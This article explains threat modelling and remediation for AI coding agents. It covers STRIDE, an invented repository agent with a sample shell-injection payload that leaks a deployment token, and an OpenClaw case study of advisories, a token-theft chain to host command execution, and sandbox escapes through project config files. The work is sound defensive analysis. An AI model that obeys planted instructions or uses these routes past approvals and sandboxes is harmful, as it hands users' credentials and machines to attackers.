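# Threat modelling and remediation in security reviews of AI coding and operations agents

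## What a security review of an AI agent examines

A security review of an AI agent examines a language model, the software around it and the access they have together. An organisation conducts a review before it lets people use the agent, and again when the agent changes. These agents write code or run computer systems. For example, when a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test, it reads the project's files, edits some of them and runs commands, and it can access the developer's credentials as it works. It also reads text written by strangers, such as bug reports, documentation and the output of other people's programs. Much of the review assesses whether strangers could use such text to gain access to whatever those credentials unlock.

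Security reviews of AI agents use two main methods from ordinary software security. In threat modelling, reviewers work from the design to list what an attacker might want and how the attacker could reach it. In static analysis, a program scans the code without running it. Both methods produce lists of possible problems. Most of the work comes afterwards, when people decide which problems are real, fix them, check the fixes and find someone willing to take responsibility for the remaining risk.

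### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), file access or a cloud interface. The ordinary software that runs the loop and provides the tools is called the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, tools, context management and guardrails in the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working directory and the user's message. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is structured text giving a tool's name and its arguments, such as the shell tool and the command `ls`. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats,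 potentially for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message with no tool call. The text in the prompt at any moment is called the context, and it grows with each tool call. A hostile sentence from the third file the agent opened is still in the context forty calls later, unless the harness has replaced the conversation with a shorter version, which may still include the sentence.

The model takes all of this in as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by getting the model to treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers planted hostile instructions in files of coding rules, gave the assistant a normal task and recorded the commands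 it ran. Across 314 planted instructions, the attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time. Those versions are old and the percentages are no guide to current models, but models still take in everything as a single stream. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, recommends viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is tricked into using it on behalf of an outsider who has none.

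A model that issues a tool call may be relaying a stranger's instructions. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The harness must decide whether to permit the call, using information that the model cannot alter. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a runtime defence, adds that the model's claim that an action is safe or that the user approved it gives the harness no further reason to permit it.

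In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested a harness mechanism called CapScope. It first makes a model call that receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code uses the result to compile a list of permitted reads, writes and commands, and freezes the list before the agent opens any file. Each sub-agent (a helper to which the main agent delegates part of the job) gets only a portion of that list, and the harness checks every tool call against it. In 300 runs on five Python repair tasks, the planted action went through in 3 of 75 runs under CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under each of three weaker arrangements. The agents completed about as many repairs with CapScope (68 of 75) as without it (68 to 72 of 75). Five small tasks are limited evidence, and CapScope does not make the model any harder to mislead. It also cannot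 help where the misled agent legitimately holds the permission that the attacker needs.

Joshi turned his list of harness rules into a 30-item checklist and applied it to the harness he had built. The harness met 11 items and failed 14, and he left five untested. The failed items include requirements to read a shell command exactly before approving it, hide credentials from every tool, and mark outside text as data.

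### Assets, boundaries and the diagram

The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of an entity, such as an application or a piece of data. The resulting threat model is a written account of a system's assets, data flows, trust boundaries, possible attacks and chosen protections. In its teaching material, Tufts University also calls for the document to state its assumptions, so that someone can challenge them later, and to include a way of checking that the protections worked.

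An asset is anything whose theft, corruption or loss the review is meant to prevent. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives passwords and money as obvious examples and customer trust as a less tangible one. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends identifying assets before attacks, and adds the integrity of prompts and of the agent's own actions to the list. A team that has listed its assets must also consider which actions the agent should never take, no matter what anyone asks.

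Reviewers next draw a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists four kinds of element in a basic diagram: external entities (people or systems outside), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the software company GitLab's guide for its own staff, shows a component of its product drawn twice, once with the named services and protocols behind it and once as a single arrow labelled "talks to". The second drawing is correct, but it has so little detail that reviewers can identify almost no threats from it.

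The reviewers draw trust boundaries on the diagram wherever data or control passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Joshi marks six in an agent harness: the model's output, content from tools and the web, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is watching. Traditional diagrams already had a boundary around the public internet, but the one around the model is new. The model belongs on the untrusted side even though the builder chose it and pays for it. Boundaries can also differ between tools in the same product. Codex confines commands from its own shell tool in a sandbox (a restricted environment), but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

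### STRIDE

Once the team has the diagram, it looks for possible attacks, usually with STRIDE, a list of six threat categories named for their initials. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote the list for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. The team goes through the diagram one element at a time and considers whether each category applies.

| Category | Meaning | Example with a coding agent |
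|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Taking on a false identity | A stranger signs a comment with a maintainer's name, and the model treats it as the maintainer's order |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | A contributor adds a line to the instruction file that the harness loads at every start |
| Repudiation | Acting and then denying it, with no record to prove otherwise | The agent commits code under a developer's account, and no log links the commit to the comment that prompted it |
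| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | The agent copies a password from a configuration file into a public bug report |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A request sends the agent into endless test runs that use up the team's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | Someone who may only write comments gets a command to run on the company's server |

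Researchers have adapted STRIDE to agents in different ways. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) groups attacks on coding harnesses into its own domains and labels each with STRIDE categories. The case for keeping the original six categories is stronger, because they name harms, and prompt injection is a way of causing harm. One planted comment could lead to any of the harms in the table. A seventh category may remind reviewers to consider these attacks, but they would still have to identify the harm each one could cause. In its own guidance, Microsoft calls STRIDE useful for novices but warns that reviewers who only work through the list can miss design flaws. GitLab does not use STRIDE formally but borrows its categories as prompts for discussion.

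### An invented repository agent

Suppose a company publishes the source code of its web service and gives an agent the job of handling bug reports. Whenever someone files an issue on the public tracker, the agent starts automatically, reads the issue, edits the repository, runs the tests and, if they pass, deploys the result to the live service. To deploy, it uses a deployment token, a secret string that the hosting provider accepts as proof of authority. The harness keeps the token in an environment variable, a named value that every program it starts can read. Careless designs like this are fairly common. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* criticizes coding agents for inheriting all of their operator's file, credential and network access on installation and then reading issue trackers as if the text in them were harmless.

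| Asset | Harm if an attacker reaches it | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment token | A stranger can publish any code to the live service until someone revokes it | Release manager |
| Source code on the main branch | A backdoor reaches every user and every copy of the project | Lead maintainer |
| Live service | Customers lose data or access | Head of operations |
| Test machine | An attacker gains a foothold in the company's network and free computing power | Infrastructure team |
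| Log of the agent's actions | Nobody can reconstruct an incident | Security team |

The diagram would show the person who files the issue, the model provider and the hosting provider as external entities. The harness and the test run would be processes, and the repository, the log and the environment variable would be data stores. The diagram would also show the flows between them.

| Data flow | Trust boundary that it crosses |
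|---|---|
| 1. Issue text goes from the tracker into the context | Public to company |
| 2. Project files go from the repository into the context | Contributors to company |
| 3. The context goes to the model, and tool calls come back to the harness | Model to harness |
| 4. The harness starts the tests, and their output goes into the context | Harness to repository code, and back |
| 5. The harness writes edits to the repository | Company to public, since anyone can read the repository |
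| 6. The harness sends code and token to the hosting provider | Company to live service |

An attacker who can only place content in issues, pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and comments has enough access to attack the agent here. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by ability and puts these at the lowest level. Microsoft recommends that each written threat name the attacker, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. Three threats stand out when described this way.

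A stranger could steal the token by filing an issue that asks for a test run on a path with a second command hidden in its name. The issue text enters by flow 1, the model copies the path into a tool call in flow 3, and the harness passes it to a shell in flow 4. The shell then runs the hidden command, which prints the token or sends it elsewhere. The attack works only if the harness builds shell commands from the model's text and test commands can read the token.

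Bouras and colleagues describe how a contributor could plant a backdoor in the source code. The contributor doctors a test file so that it prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the build needs a new one, whose value the contributor has chosen. The notice comes back as test output in flow 4, the model requests an edit to the file that holds the key, and flow 5 writes the edit to the main branch. A rule that blocks forbidden commands and access to secret files would not stop this attack, because it uses neither.

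The last threat is to the live service. A stranger files an issue claiming that customers are losing data, that the tests themselves are broken and that the attached change must be deployed at once. The model calls the deployment tool, and the change reaches the live service through flow 6. The stranger has used the token without seeing it, with the agent acting as a confused deputy.

The team picks a protection for each threat. It can remove the token from the test environment or, as CapScope does, prevent any sub-agent that reads test output from editing source code. The harness can guard against the false emergency by refusing any deployment that lacks either passing tests or a human's approval. GitLab opens a tracking issue for every threat, with a named person and a due date, and a security engineer reviews the protection before the code is merged. The company now also offers its staff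 an agent that drafts threat models. The feature's team and then the security team must check each draft.

### From source to sink

The second and third threats involve no faulty line of code, and a scanner would have nothing to report about them. The first does have one. Here is the tool that runs the tests, in Python:

```python
def run_tests(args):
    path = args["path"]
    command = "pytest " + path
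    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

`args` holds the arguments of the model's tool call, and `pytest` is a common program for running tests. The function works as intended when the path is `tests/`. But if the path is `tests/; printenv DEPLOY_TOKEN`, the shell treats the semicolon as a separator between two commands, so it runs the tests and then prints the token. The function's last line returns the token to the model's context.

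This kind of static analysis follows untrusted data from a source, where it enters the program, to a sink, a sensitive operation that it may reach. The source is `args["path"]` on line 2, and the sink is the call on line 4, where `shell=True` passes the string to a shell. The scanner marks the value at the source as tainted, carries the mark through the assignment on line 3, finds it at the sink and writes a report.

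Suppose line 2 read `path = SUITES[args["suite"]]`, where `SUITES` is a fixed table with entries `tests/fast` and `tests/full`. A scanner that marks everything derived from a tool argument would still report line 4, but this would be a false positive because the attacker could choose only between two harmless strings.

The original six lines can produce a false negative without any changes. Many rule sets were written for web applications and list the fields of web requests as sources. If a scanner's list omits the arguments of tool calls, the scanner treats the value on line 2 as untainted and misses the flaw. The remedy is to add those arguments to the list, following the principle Microsoft (2026) drew from its study of agent frameworks that any tool parameter the model can influence counts as attacker-controlled input.

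That study gives two cases from Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In one, a search tool inserted the model's `city` argument into a line of Python and passed the line to `eval()`, which executes text as code. The researchers used a single prompt to start a program on the host machine. The path from source to sink is short, and a scanner with the right list of sources and sinks could trace it. The other case would have been harder to catch. An annotation added by mistake made a function that saves a downloaded file to the host available to the model as a tool. This made the function's file path a source, even though the code inside the function looked like ordinary file handling.

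### One finding, from report to acceptance

The scanner's report on line 4 is a finding, meaning that a tool has flagged a particular place that may be defective. A finding is different from a threat, a vulnerability or a weakness. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence with an undesirable effect on the system, and a vulnerability as the unfortunate characteristic that makes the threat possible. The theft of the token by a stranger is a threat, and was listed as one before anyone had read the code. A weakness is a type of mistake that recurs across programs but does damage in only some of them, such as building shell commands by joining strings. Line 4 contains this weakness, and it is a vulnerability because public text can reach it in this agent and an attacker could use it to get a token. In a script that only its author runs, the same line would still contain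 the weakness but probably wouldn't be a vulnerability.

During triage, an engineer determines which of these the team has. The engineer compares the finding with the threat model and sees that flow 1 brings in outside text and that flow 4 can reach the token. The engineer then writes a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the exploit, by calling `run_tests` directly with the hostile path and a dummy token. Testing through the model would be less conclusive, because the same input can produce a different reply each time and a refusal would be evidence about only one attempt. For the same reason, Microsoft's guidance on AI systems advises against the traditional practice of ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a large deployment. Impact should set the priority, and a stolen deployment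 token ranks near the top.

The team now records a disposition, its decision on the finding. There are five.

- Fixed: the defect is gone from the code.
- Mitigated: the defect is still there, and another control blocks it or limits the damage.
- False positive: the defect does not exist, as with the fixed table of test suites.
- Out of scope: the behaviour is real, but the threat model excludes the attacker or the harm. A report that begins with an attacker who already controls the maintainer's machine usually ends here.
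- Accepted: the defect remains and an accountable person has agreed to live with it.

Tufts University lists four responses to a threat: mitigate, eliminate, transfer or accept it. These do not correspond exactly to the dispositions of findings. If a team transfers a threat, for instance by requiring customers to change a default setting, the flaw remains in its code and the finding is mitigated at best.

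The team chooses to fix line 4 in the invented agent. The engineer drops `shell=True` and passes the program and the path as separate items, so a semicolon is treated as part of the file name. The new code also works out the full path and refuses anything outside the test directory. Passing the full path prevents `pytest` from reading a value that begins with a hyphen as an option. Merely rejecting paths that contain a semicolon could fail in the same way as an earlier filter in Semantic Kernel. Its developers had foreseen the danger of `eval()` and screened the text for names such as `exec` and `open`, but Microsoft's researchers got past the screen with names that were not on the list. The eventual fix relied mainly on an allowlist of known-safe constructs and function calls.

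The retest begins with the original proof of concept, which should now fail, and an ordinary path, which should still work. The engineer then tries variants that the first report did not mention: a line break in place of the semicolon, a path that uses `../` to leave the directory, and a link that points elsewhere. The engineer also reruns the scanner, but a clean result is weak evidence because a rewrite can hide an unsafe data flow from the scanner without removing it. Microsoft points out that an upgrade fixes the vulnerability but does not show whether anyone exploited it beforehand. It advises defenders to search the records of the whole vulnerable period and to replace the agent's credentials if they find anything suspicious. If the invented agent had been running in public, its owner would do well to replace the token even if the search found nothing, because sparse logs may not record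 an attack. These steps are all part of remediation, the work of removing a vulnerability and its consequences.

The residual risk here is larger than one would expect from the finished ticket. `pytest` imports the project's own modules, as Bouras and colleagues note, so a malicious file in the repository runs as soon as the tests do, even if its path is ordinary. Liu and colleagues found that attacks still succeeded after they had disabled the assistant's terminal, through hostile calls in source files that a developer would later run. The token can therefore still be stolen while it remains in the environment, even though the finding is closed, so the team moves it to a separate process that can only deploy and runs the tests in a sandbox without network access. A flaw in the sandbox could still expose the test machine, and a tired human approver could still fall for a convincing false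 emergency.

An accountable person or body has to decide whether to accept the residual risk. Formal acceptance is a recorded decision that the system may go into use with that risk (US federal and EU rules have their own legal forms of it). In the example, the head of operations, who owns the live service, would sign for a named version of the agent, with the remaining risks in writing. Microsoft describes residual risk in AI systems as expected, because models do not behave the same way every time, but it also advises rethinking any feature that nobody can defend without unacceptable harm. The head of operations might reasonably remove the agent's ability to deploy automatically and have a person start each deployment instead. Either way, the decision covers the agent as the team described it. If a developer later connects a tool that sends e-mail, the diagram has a new flow to the outside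 that nobody has accepted.

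## How OpenClaw's threat model was built

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can run shell commands, edit files, control a web browser and send messages. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, spread quickly and took its present name in January 2026. Its contributors publish a threat model, and outside researchers have reported hundreds of vulnerabilities in the code, so a reader can compare the attacks the project expected with the flaws found.

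*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the path of a message. An adapter for the messaging app checks the sender against a list of allowed people and passes the message to the gateway, the central program that authenticates connections and routes traffic. The gateway passes it to the harness. If the model then calls a shell command, the harness can send the request back through the gateway to a privileged process on the user's machine, which checks the command against an approved list. Commands run either directly on the machine or in a Docker container, which is an isolated environment.

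Users add abilities by installing skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that anyone can publish on the ClawHub marketplace. At the start of a session, the harness copies each skill's instruction file into the context, where it has the same authority as the user's instructions.

### Scope, boundaries and flows

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* covers the harness, the gateway, the messaging channels, ClawHub and MCP servers, and part of the phone and desktop apps. Contributors still label it a draft and keep revising it. The edition of 4 February 2026 put nothing out of scope. The current edition relies on a separate policy for which reports the project will reject, such as reports of prompt injection that crosses no boundary.

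The model has five trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Messages from apps to the gateway | Pairing codes for new devices, lists of allowed senders, tokens or passwords |
| Session isolation | Messages from the gateway to one conversation | A separate session for each agent, channel and sender |
| Tool execution | Tool calls to the sandbox or the user's machine | Docker sandbox by default, or approval of commands |
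| External content | Web pages, e-mails and automatic notifications | Markers around outside text and a warning to the model |
| Supply chain | Skills from ClawHub | Scans for malicious code, minimum account age of 14 days |

It also numbers six data flows. User messages go from a channel to the gateway (F1) and on to the agent (F2). The agent sends calls to its tools (F3), requests to outside websites (F4) and replies to the channel (F6). Skill code goes from ClawHub to the agent (F5).

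The drawing stacks the boundaries in a column, with arrows leading from the messaging apps at the top to ClawHub at the bottom, but an attacker does not have to pass every boundary in turn. Skill code enters at the agent, so someone who publishes a malicious skill never faces the sender checks at the gateway.

The list of flows also has gaps. It includes requests to websites but not the pages they return, even though those pages are the reason for the external content boundary. No flow returns tool output to the agent or includes the model provider. F3 runs straight from the agent to its tools and leaves out the trip back through the gateway, much like GitLab's "talks to" arrow. One of the most serious attacks on OpenClaw used that route through the gateway.

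### Threats and attack chains

The contributors organised their threats with ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE maintains. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage, and then by technique, the method used to achieve it. A team using ATLAS follows an attacker from first scouting to final damage, rather than going through a diagram element by element as it would with STRIDE.

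OpenClaw's model lists 22 threats under eight headings: reconnaissance, initial access, execution, persistence (keeping a foothold), defence evasion, discovery, collection and exfiltration (gathering data and sending it out), and impact. Each threat's entry gives the attack vector, the affected components, the current protections, the residual risk and a recommendation. In a typical entry, T-EXFIL-001 under *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)*, an injected instruction makes the agent send private data to the attacker's server through its web tool. The current protection blocks requests to internal network addresses, but it doesn't stop this attack because the attacker's server is on the public internet. The entry rates the residual risk as high and recommends a list of permitted addresses.

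The contributors also join some of the threats into three attack chains:

- An attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past ClawHub's checks and harvests credentials.
- An attacker injects a prompt, gets a command past the approval step and runs it on the user's machine.
- An attacker poisons a web page, the agent fetches it and follows its instructions, and data goes to the attacker.

MITRE (2026) published its own investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February, five days after the date on the early edition. It covers four attacks that researchers had found or demonstrated. Some of the tactics it maps them to, including privilege escalation, are not used in OpenClaw's model. MITRE classes "Escape to Host", in which the agent's commands run outside their container, as privilege escalation. None of OpenClaw's 22 threats is a sandbox escape. The closest is T-IMPACT-001, command execution on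 the user's machine, and its entry attributes the residual risk to users who switch the sandbox off. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), an independent analysis from the same month, lists sandbox escape as a separate threat.

One of MITRE's cases also undercuts a rating in the threat model. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* rates the residual risk of tampering with the agent's settings as medium because the attacker needs local access. In MITRE's case, the victim only had to click a link to a malicious web page. The page reached the gateway through the victim's browser and changed the agent's settings, after which the attacker could turn off user confirmation and run commands on the machine. That flaw affects older versions, but it is still a poor assumption that an attacker needs local access when the agent can edit files on a stranger's instructions.

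### A reconstructed list of assets

The main page of the threat model doesn't list assets. The list below is reconstructed from the threats and flows, and OpenClaw's contributors might divide the assets differently.

| Asset | Threats that imply it | Related flows |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and passwords for channels, model providers and other services | T-ACCESS-003, T-EXFIL-003 | F5 |
| The user's computer | T-EXEC-004, T-IMPACT-001 | F3 |
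| Conversations and private data in the context | T-DISC-002, T-EXFIL-001, T-EXFIL-002 | F2, F4, F6 |
| The right to instruct the agent | T-ACCESS-001, T-ACCESS-002 | F1 |
| The agent's settings and tool policies | T-PERSIST-003 | None |
| Installed skills | T-PERSIST-001, T-PERSIST-002 | F5 |
| Paid model usage and computing power | T-IMPACT-002 | F1, F3 |
| The user's reputation with contacts | T-IMPACT-003 | F6 |

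Sorting threats by asset groups some that ATLAS separates. T-ACCESS-003, the theft of stored tokens, falls under initial access, and T-EXFIL-003, credential harvesting by a skill, falls under exfiltration, but both can expose the same tokens. The contributors recommend encrypting tokens on disk to counter T-ACCESS-003. Encryption would help if someone copied a backup, but much less against a malicious skill, which runs with the agent's privileges and can read whatever the agent can.

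None of the six flows covers the settings, so a reviewer who worked only from those flows would not consider how an attacker might change them. The reconstruction can also miss assets, because it recovers only those that some threat already mentions. Huang's analysis includes two more assets, the agent's browser profiles, with their cookies and saved logins, and the memory store that informs later conversations. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and skill output in memory without recording which was which. A sentence from a hostile page could therefore reappear weeks later as if the user had said it.

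### The risk matrix

The contributors rank 13 of the 22 threats by likelihood and impact. P0 means immediate work, P1 short-term and P2 medium-term.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-EXEC-001: prompt injection in a message | High | Critical | Critical | P0 |
| T-PERSIST-001: malicious skill | High | Critical | Critical | P0 |
| **T-EXFIL-003: skill harvests credentials** | Medium | Critical | **Critical** | P0 |
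| **T-IMPACT-001: commands on the user's machine** | Medium | Critical | **High** | P1 |
| T-EXEC-002: prompt injection in fetched content | High | High | High | P1 |
| T-EXEC-004: command gets past approval | Medium | High | High | P1 |
| T-ACCESS-003: theft of stored tokens | Medium | High | High | P1 |
| T-EXFIL-001: data leaves in a web request | Medium | High | High | P1 |
| **T-IMPACT-002: exhaustion of credit or computing power** | High | Medium | **High** | P1 |
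| **T-EVADE-001: skill gets past ClawHub's checks** | High | Medium | **Medium** | P2 |
| T-ACCESS-001: interception of a pairing code | Low | High | Medium | P2 |
| T-ACCESS-002: impersonation of an allowed sender | Low | High | Medium | P2 |
| T-PERSIST-002: malicious update to a popular skill | Low | High | Medium | P2 |

A risk matrix normally gives two threats with the same likelihood and impact the same risk level. The rows in bold are exceptions. T-EXFIL-003 and T-IMPACT-001 both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but T-EXFIL-003 is rated critical risk and T-IMPACT-001 high. T-IMPACT-002 and T-EVADE-001 both have high likelihood and medium impact, but T-IMPACT-002 is rated high risk and T-EVADE-001 medium.

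The threat model includes no explanation for either exception. The difference may be justified, because an attacker who wants to run commands must usually get past the approval step or the sandbox, while a malicious skill can read credentials as soon as the user installs it. But a difference in how easy the attacks are belongs in the likelihood column, where someone could check it.

The priority column follows the risk column in every row, so the inconsistent risk ratings also affect the order of work. If medium likelihood and critical impact always meant a critical risk, command execution would move up to P0. The most relevant recommendation, to improve the approval prompts and the analysis of commands, is now P1, and there would be a strong case for raising it too. If the combination always meant a high risk, credential harvesting would drop to P1, but this would change little because the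 recommended fix also addresses malicious skills, which are P0 either way.

For the other pair, there is a better case for raising T-EVADE-001 to P1 than for lowering T-IMPACT-002 to P2. OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* lists no current protection against T-IMPACT-002, so lowering its priority would delay the first protection, a limit on requests per sender. T-EVADE-001, getting past ClawHub's checks, does limited damage by itself, which may explain its medium impact, but it is the middle step of a chain whose other two steps are both P0.

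The ratings in the individual entries also differ from those in the matrix. The residual risk of T-IMPACT-001 (command execution) is rated critical in its entry, but the matrix lists the threat as high. T-PERSIST-001 (malicious skills) has a high residual risk in its entry and a critical rating in the matrix. The matrix cannot be showing risk before protections, because the protections would then have made command execution more dangerous. It cannot be showing risk after protections either, because malicious skills would then be rated high.

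The contributors most likely updated the entries but not the matrix. Since February they have lowered the residual risk of T-PERSIST-001 from critical to high and that of T-EVADE-001 from high to medium, as OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* records. All 13 rows of the matrix have stayed the same since the February edition.

The rating for prompt injection, which was critical in February, changed the most. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* now bases it on the model the user chooses, citing a public attack contest in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. According to the same entry, attackers who adapt to a defence still succeed more than 80% of the time. A reviewer should give this higher figure more weight, because an attacker who wants a particular user's credentials can keep trying.

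Nine threats are missing from the matrix and so have no priority. One is T-EXEC-003, whose entry lists a high residual risk. In this threat, an attacker controls the arguments of a tool call, as in the invented repository agent's shell flaw. Another is the discovery of exposed gateways, which OpenClaw's *Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002)* rates as medium. According to MITRE, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet in January 2026 and could read credentials and get full control of the container.

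In late November 2026 the threat model still listed two P0 recommendations as open: run skills in a sandbox, and check the agent's output before sensitive actions. Both were on the list on 4 February. A third, to finish connecting ClawHub to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, has since come off the list.

Sandboxing skills would address the main weakness in T-EXFIL-003, but it would not stop an attack that Suwansathit and colleagues describe. A skill that claimed to look up share prices contained only instructions telling the agent that the user must first install a helper program. The agent passed this on, and a user who followed the advice would run the attacker's program outside any sandbox for skills. The scanners also had little to detect, because the malicious code was on other websites.

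### What 470 advisories add

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 470 security advisories (notices of individual vulnerabilities) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The advisories came in three waves: 73 by 16 February, 150 more by the end of the month, and 247 after that. The researchers classified them by attack surface, meaning the interface where an attacker interacts with the system, and mapped each surface to the stages of an attack. They then compared the code before and after selected fixes to find which assumption had failed.

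| Attack surface | What it covers | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections, roles and access tokens | 121 |
| Channel input | Messages and sender checks for 15 platforms | 119 |
| Exec policy | The filter that decides which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | The step from the model's call to the tool | 69 |
| Container boundary | The Docker sandbox | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Installation and loading of extensions | 28 |
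| Agent context | Everything the model reads | 11 |
| Host operating system | The user's files, shell and network | 3 |
| Model provider | The connection to the model | 2 |
| Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | 1 |

The gateway and channel input together account for just over half of the advisories, and the gateway has the most of critical or high severity (54). In the threat model, the gateway appears mainly as a protection, where OpenClaw checks senders and tokens, and no entry covers the general case of those checks being faulty. The threat model also has no entry for sandbox escape, which would cover the 39 advisories on the container boundary.

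The low count for agent context does not mean that the risk of prompt injection is low. Advisories normally record defects that can be fixed in code, and there may be no such defect when a model follows instructions in untrusted text. OpenClaw's reporting rules also exclude prompt injection that crosses no boundary. The counts also depend on where researchers looked. In a smaller sample of 190 advisories from February, the command filter had the most, with 46, followed by the gateway with 40. The table is therefore useful for finding where code needs work, but it does not reliably estimate how often attackers will use each route.

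The matrix gives impersonation of an allowed sender (T-ACCESS-002) a low likelihood, but the study's February sample alone contained 13 advisories in which someone could get past a list of allowed senders, all with the same cause. The adapter for Nextcloud Talk, for example, checked the list against both the sender's permanent account ID and their display name. If the owner had allowed "alice", any user of that server could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. Developers had made the same mistake separately for several other platforms. A test for Telegram confirmed that matching by username worked, so the flaw appeared to be intended behaviour.

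Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single identity check that all adapters share, and OpenClaw has since built something close to this. OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)* describes four grades of identifier: verified, asserted, unverified and mutable (changeable by the user). When a message arrives, the check takes the grade of the entry on the list or of the sender's identifier, whichever is weaker, and by default requires at least "asserted". A changeable display name therefore fails even if it matches the list exactly. Work on individual channels continues, and the residual risk is still medium. The likelihood in the matrix is still low, which was hard to defend in February but may now be right.

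### How moderate flaws combine

Suwansathit and colleagues' most important finding for remediation is that three flaws of moderate or high severity combined into a complete attack on the user's machine. OpenClaw made its trust decisions separately in each layer, and often at each place in the code that performed a sensitive operation.

The agent had a tool for communicating with the gateway, and a call to the tool could include the gateway's address. The tool accepted any address, so a misled model could supply the address of an attacker's server. The software then connected to that server and sent it the real gateway's access token as part of the normal handshake. With the token, the attacker could log in to the real gateway as an operator and send commands to the user's machine, including one that changed the list of approved programs. The attacker could add a program to that list, and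 it would run with the user's full privileges the next time the agent executed a command.

Each layer relied on an assumption that seemed reasonable in isolation. The tool's developers assumed that callers would supply only safe addresses, and the gateway's developers assumed that anyone allowed to run commands could also decide which commands needed approval. No part of the system monitored the whole sequence, from the model's tool call to the program running on the user's machine, so none could detect that it was an attack.

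The project's fixes stopped some internal callers from supplying an address, limited the agent's tool to local addresses and the one the user had configured, and made the commands that edit the approval list unavailable through that gateway route.

Fixing any necessary step stops this exact attack, but the attacker can often replace that step with another flaw. The unchecked address was in both the tool and the code that sent outgoing messages, so fixing one would have left the other. If the project had fixed only those two, an attacker could still have taken a token from a configuration file, where OpenClaw stores tokens as plain text, and used it to change the approval list. If the project had protected only the approval list, an attacker with a stolen token would still have had operator access and could have looked for a way past the command filter, which has 77 advisories of its own.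 A token stolen before the update could also remain useful until the user replaced it.

A retest should therefore cover the chain as well as the individual fix. The reviewer assumes that the attacker has what the repaired step used to provide, here a valid token, and checks how far the attack gets. The threat model's second chain, from prompt injection through the approval step to command execution, would be a good starting point, but it needs a branch for the attack through the gateway. The entry for its approval step, T-EXEC-004, describes disguised commands that get past the filter. In the gateway attack, the attacker has already rewritten the list, so the command needs no disguise.

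Suwansathit and colleagues propose one common checkpoint for every command sent to the user's machine. It would check who started the request (the user, the agent or another session), the command and its arguments. This would have caught the change to the approval list if the checkpoint could tell an operator from a thief with the operator's token. The researchers did not build it, and a mistake in it would affect every layer. But a team can review one set of rules far more easily than dozens of separate checks written by people who did not know about one another.

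### Flows out of the sandbox

A different kind of missing flow left other agents open to attack. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports attacks on the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this kind of activity, but they demonstrated working attacks and the vendors confirmed them.

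In almost every case the agent wrote a file in the project folder, as it was allowed to do, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later read the file and acted on it, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox. Besides source code, project folders hold settings that tell an editor or a build tool which programs to start. An agent that can write those settings can therefore make a program run on the user's machine.

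Other attacks used background services such as Docker, which the agent could reach from inside the sandbox and which could do things the agent could not. Some tools also approved a command because its name looked harmless, without checking what its arguments would make it do.

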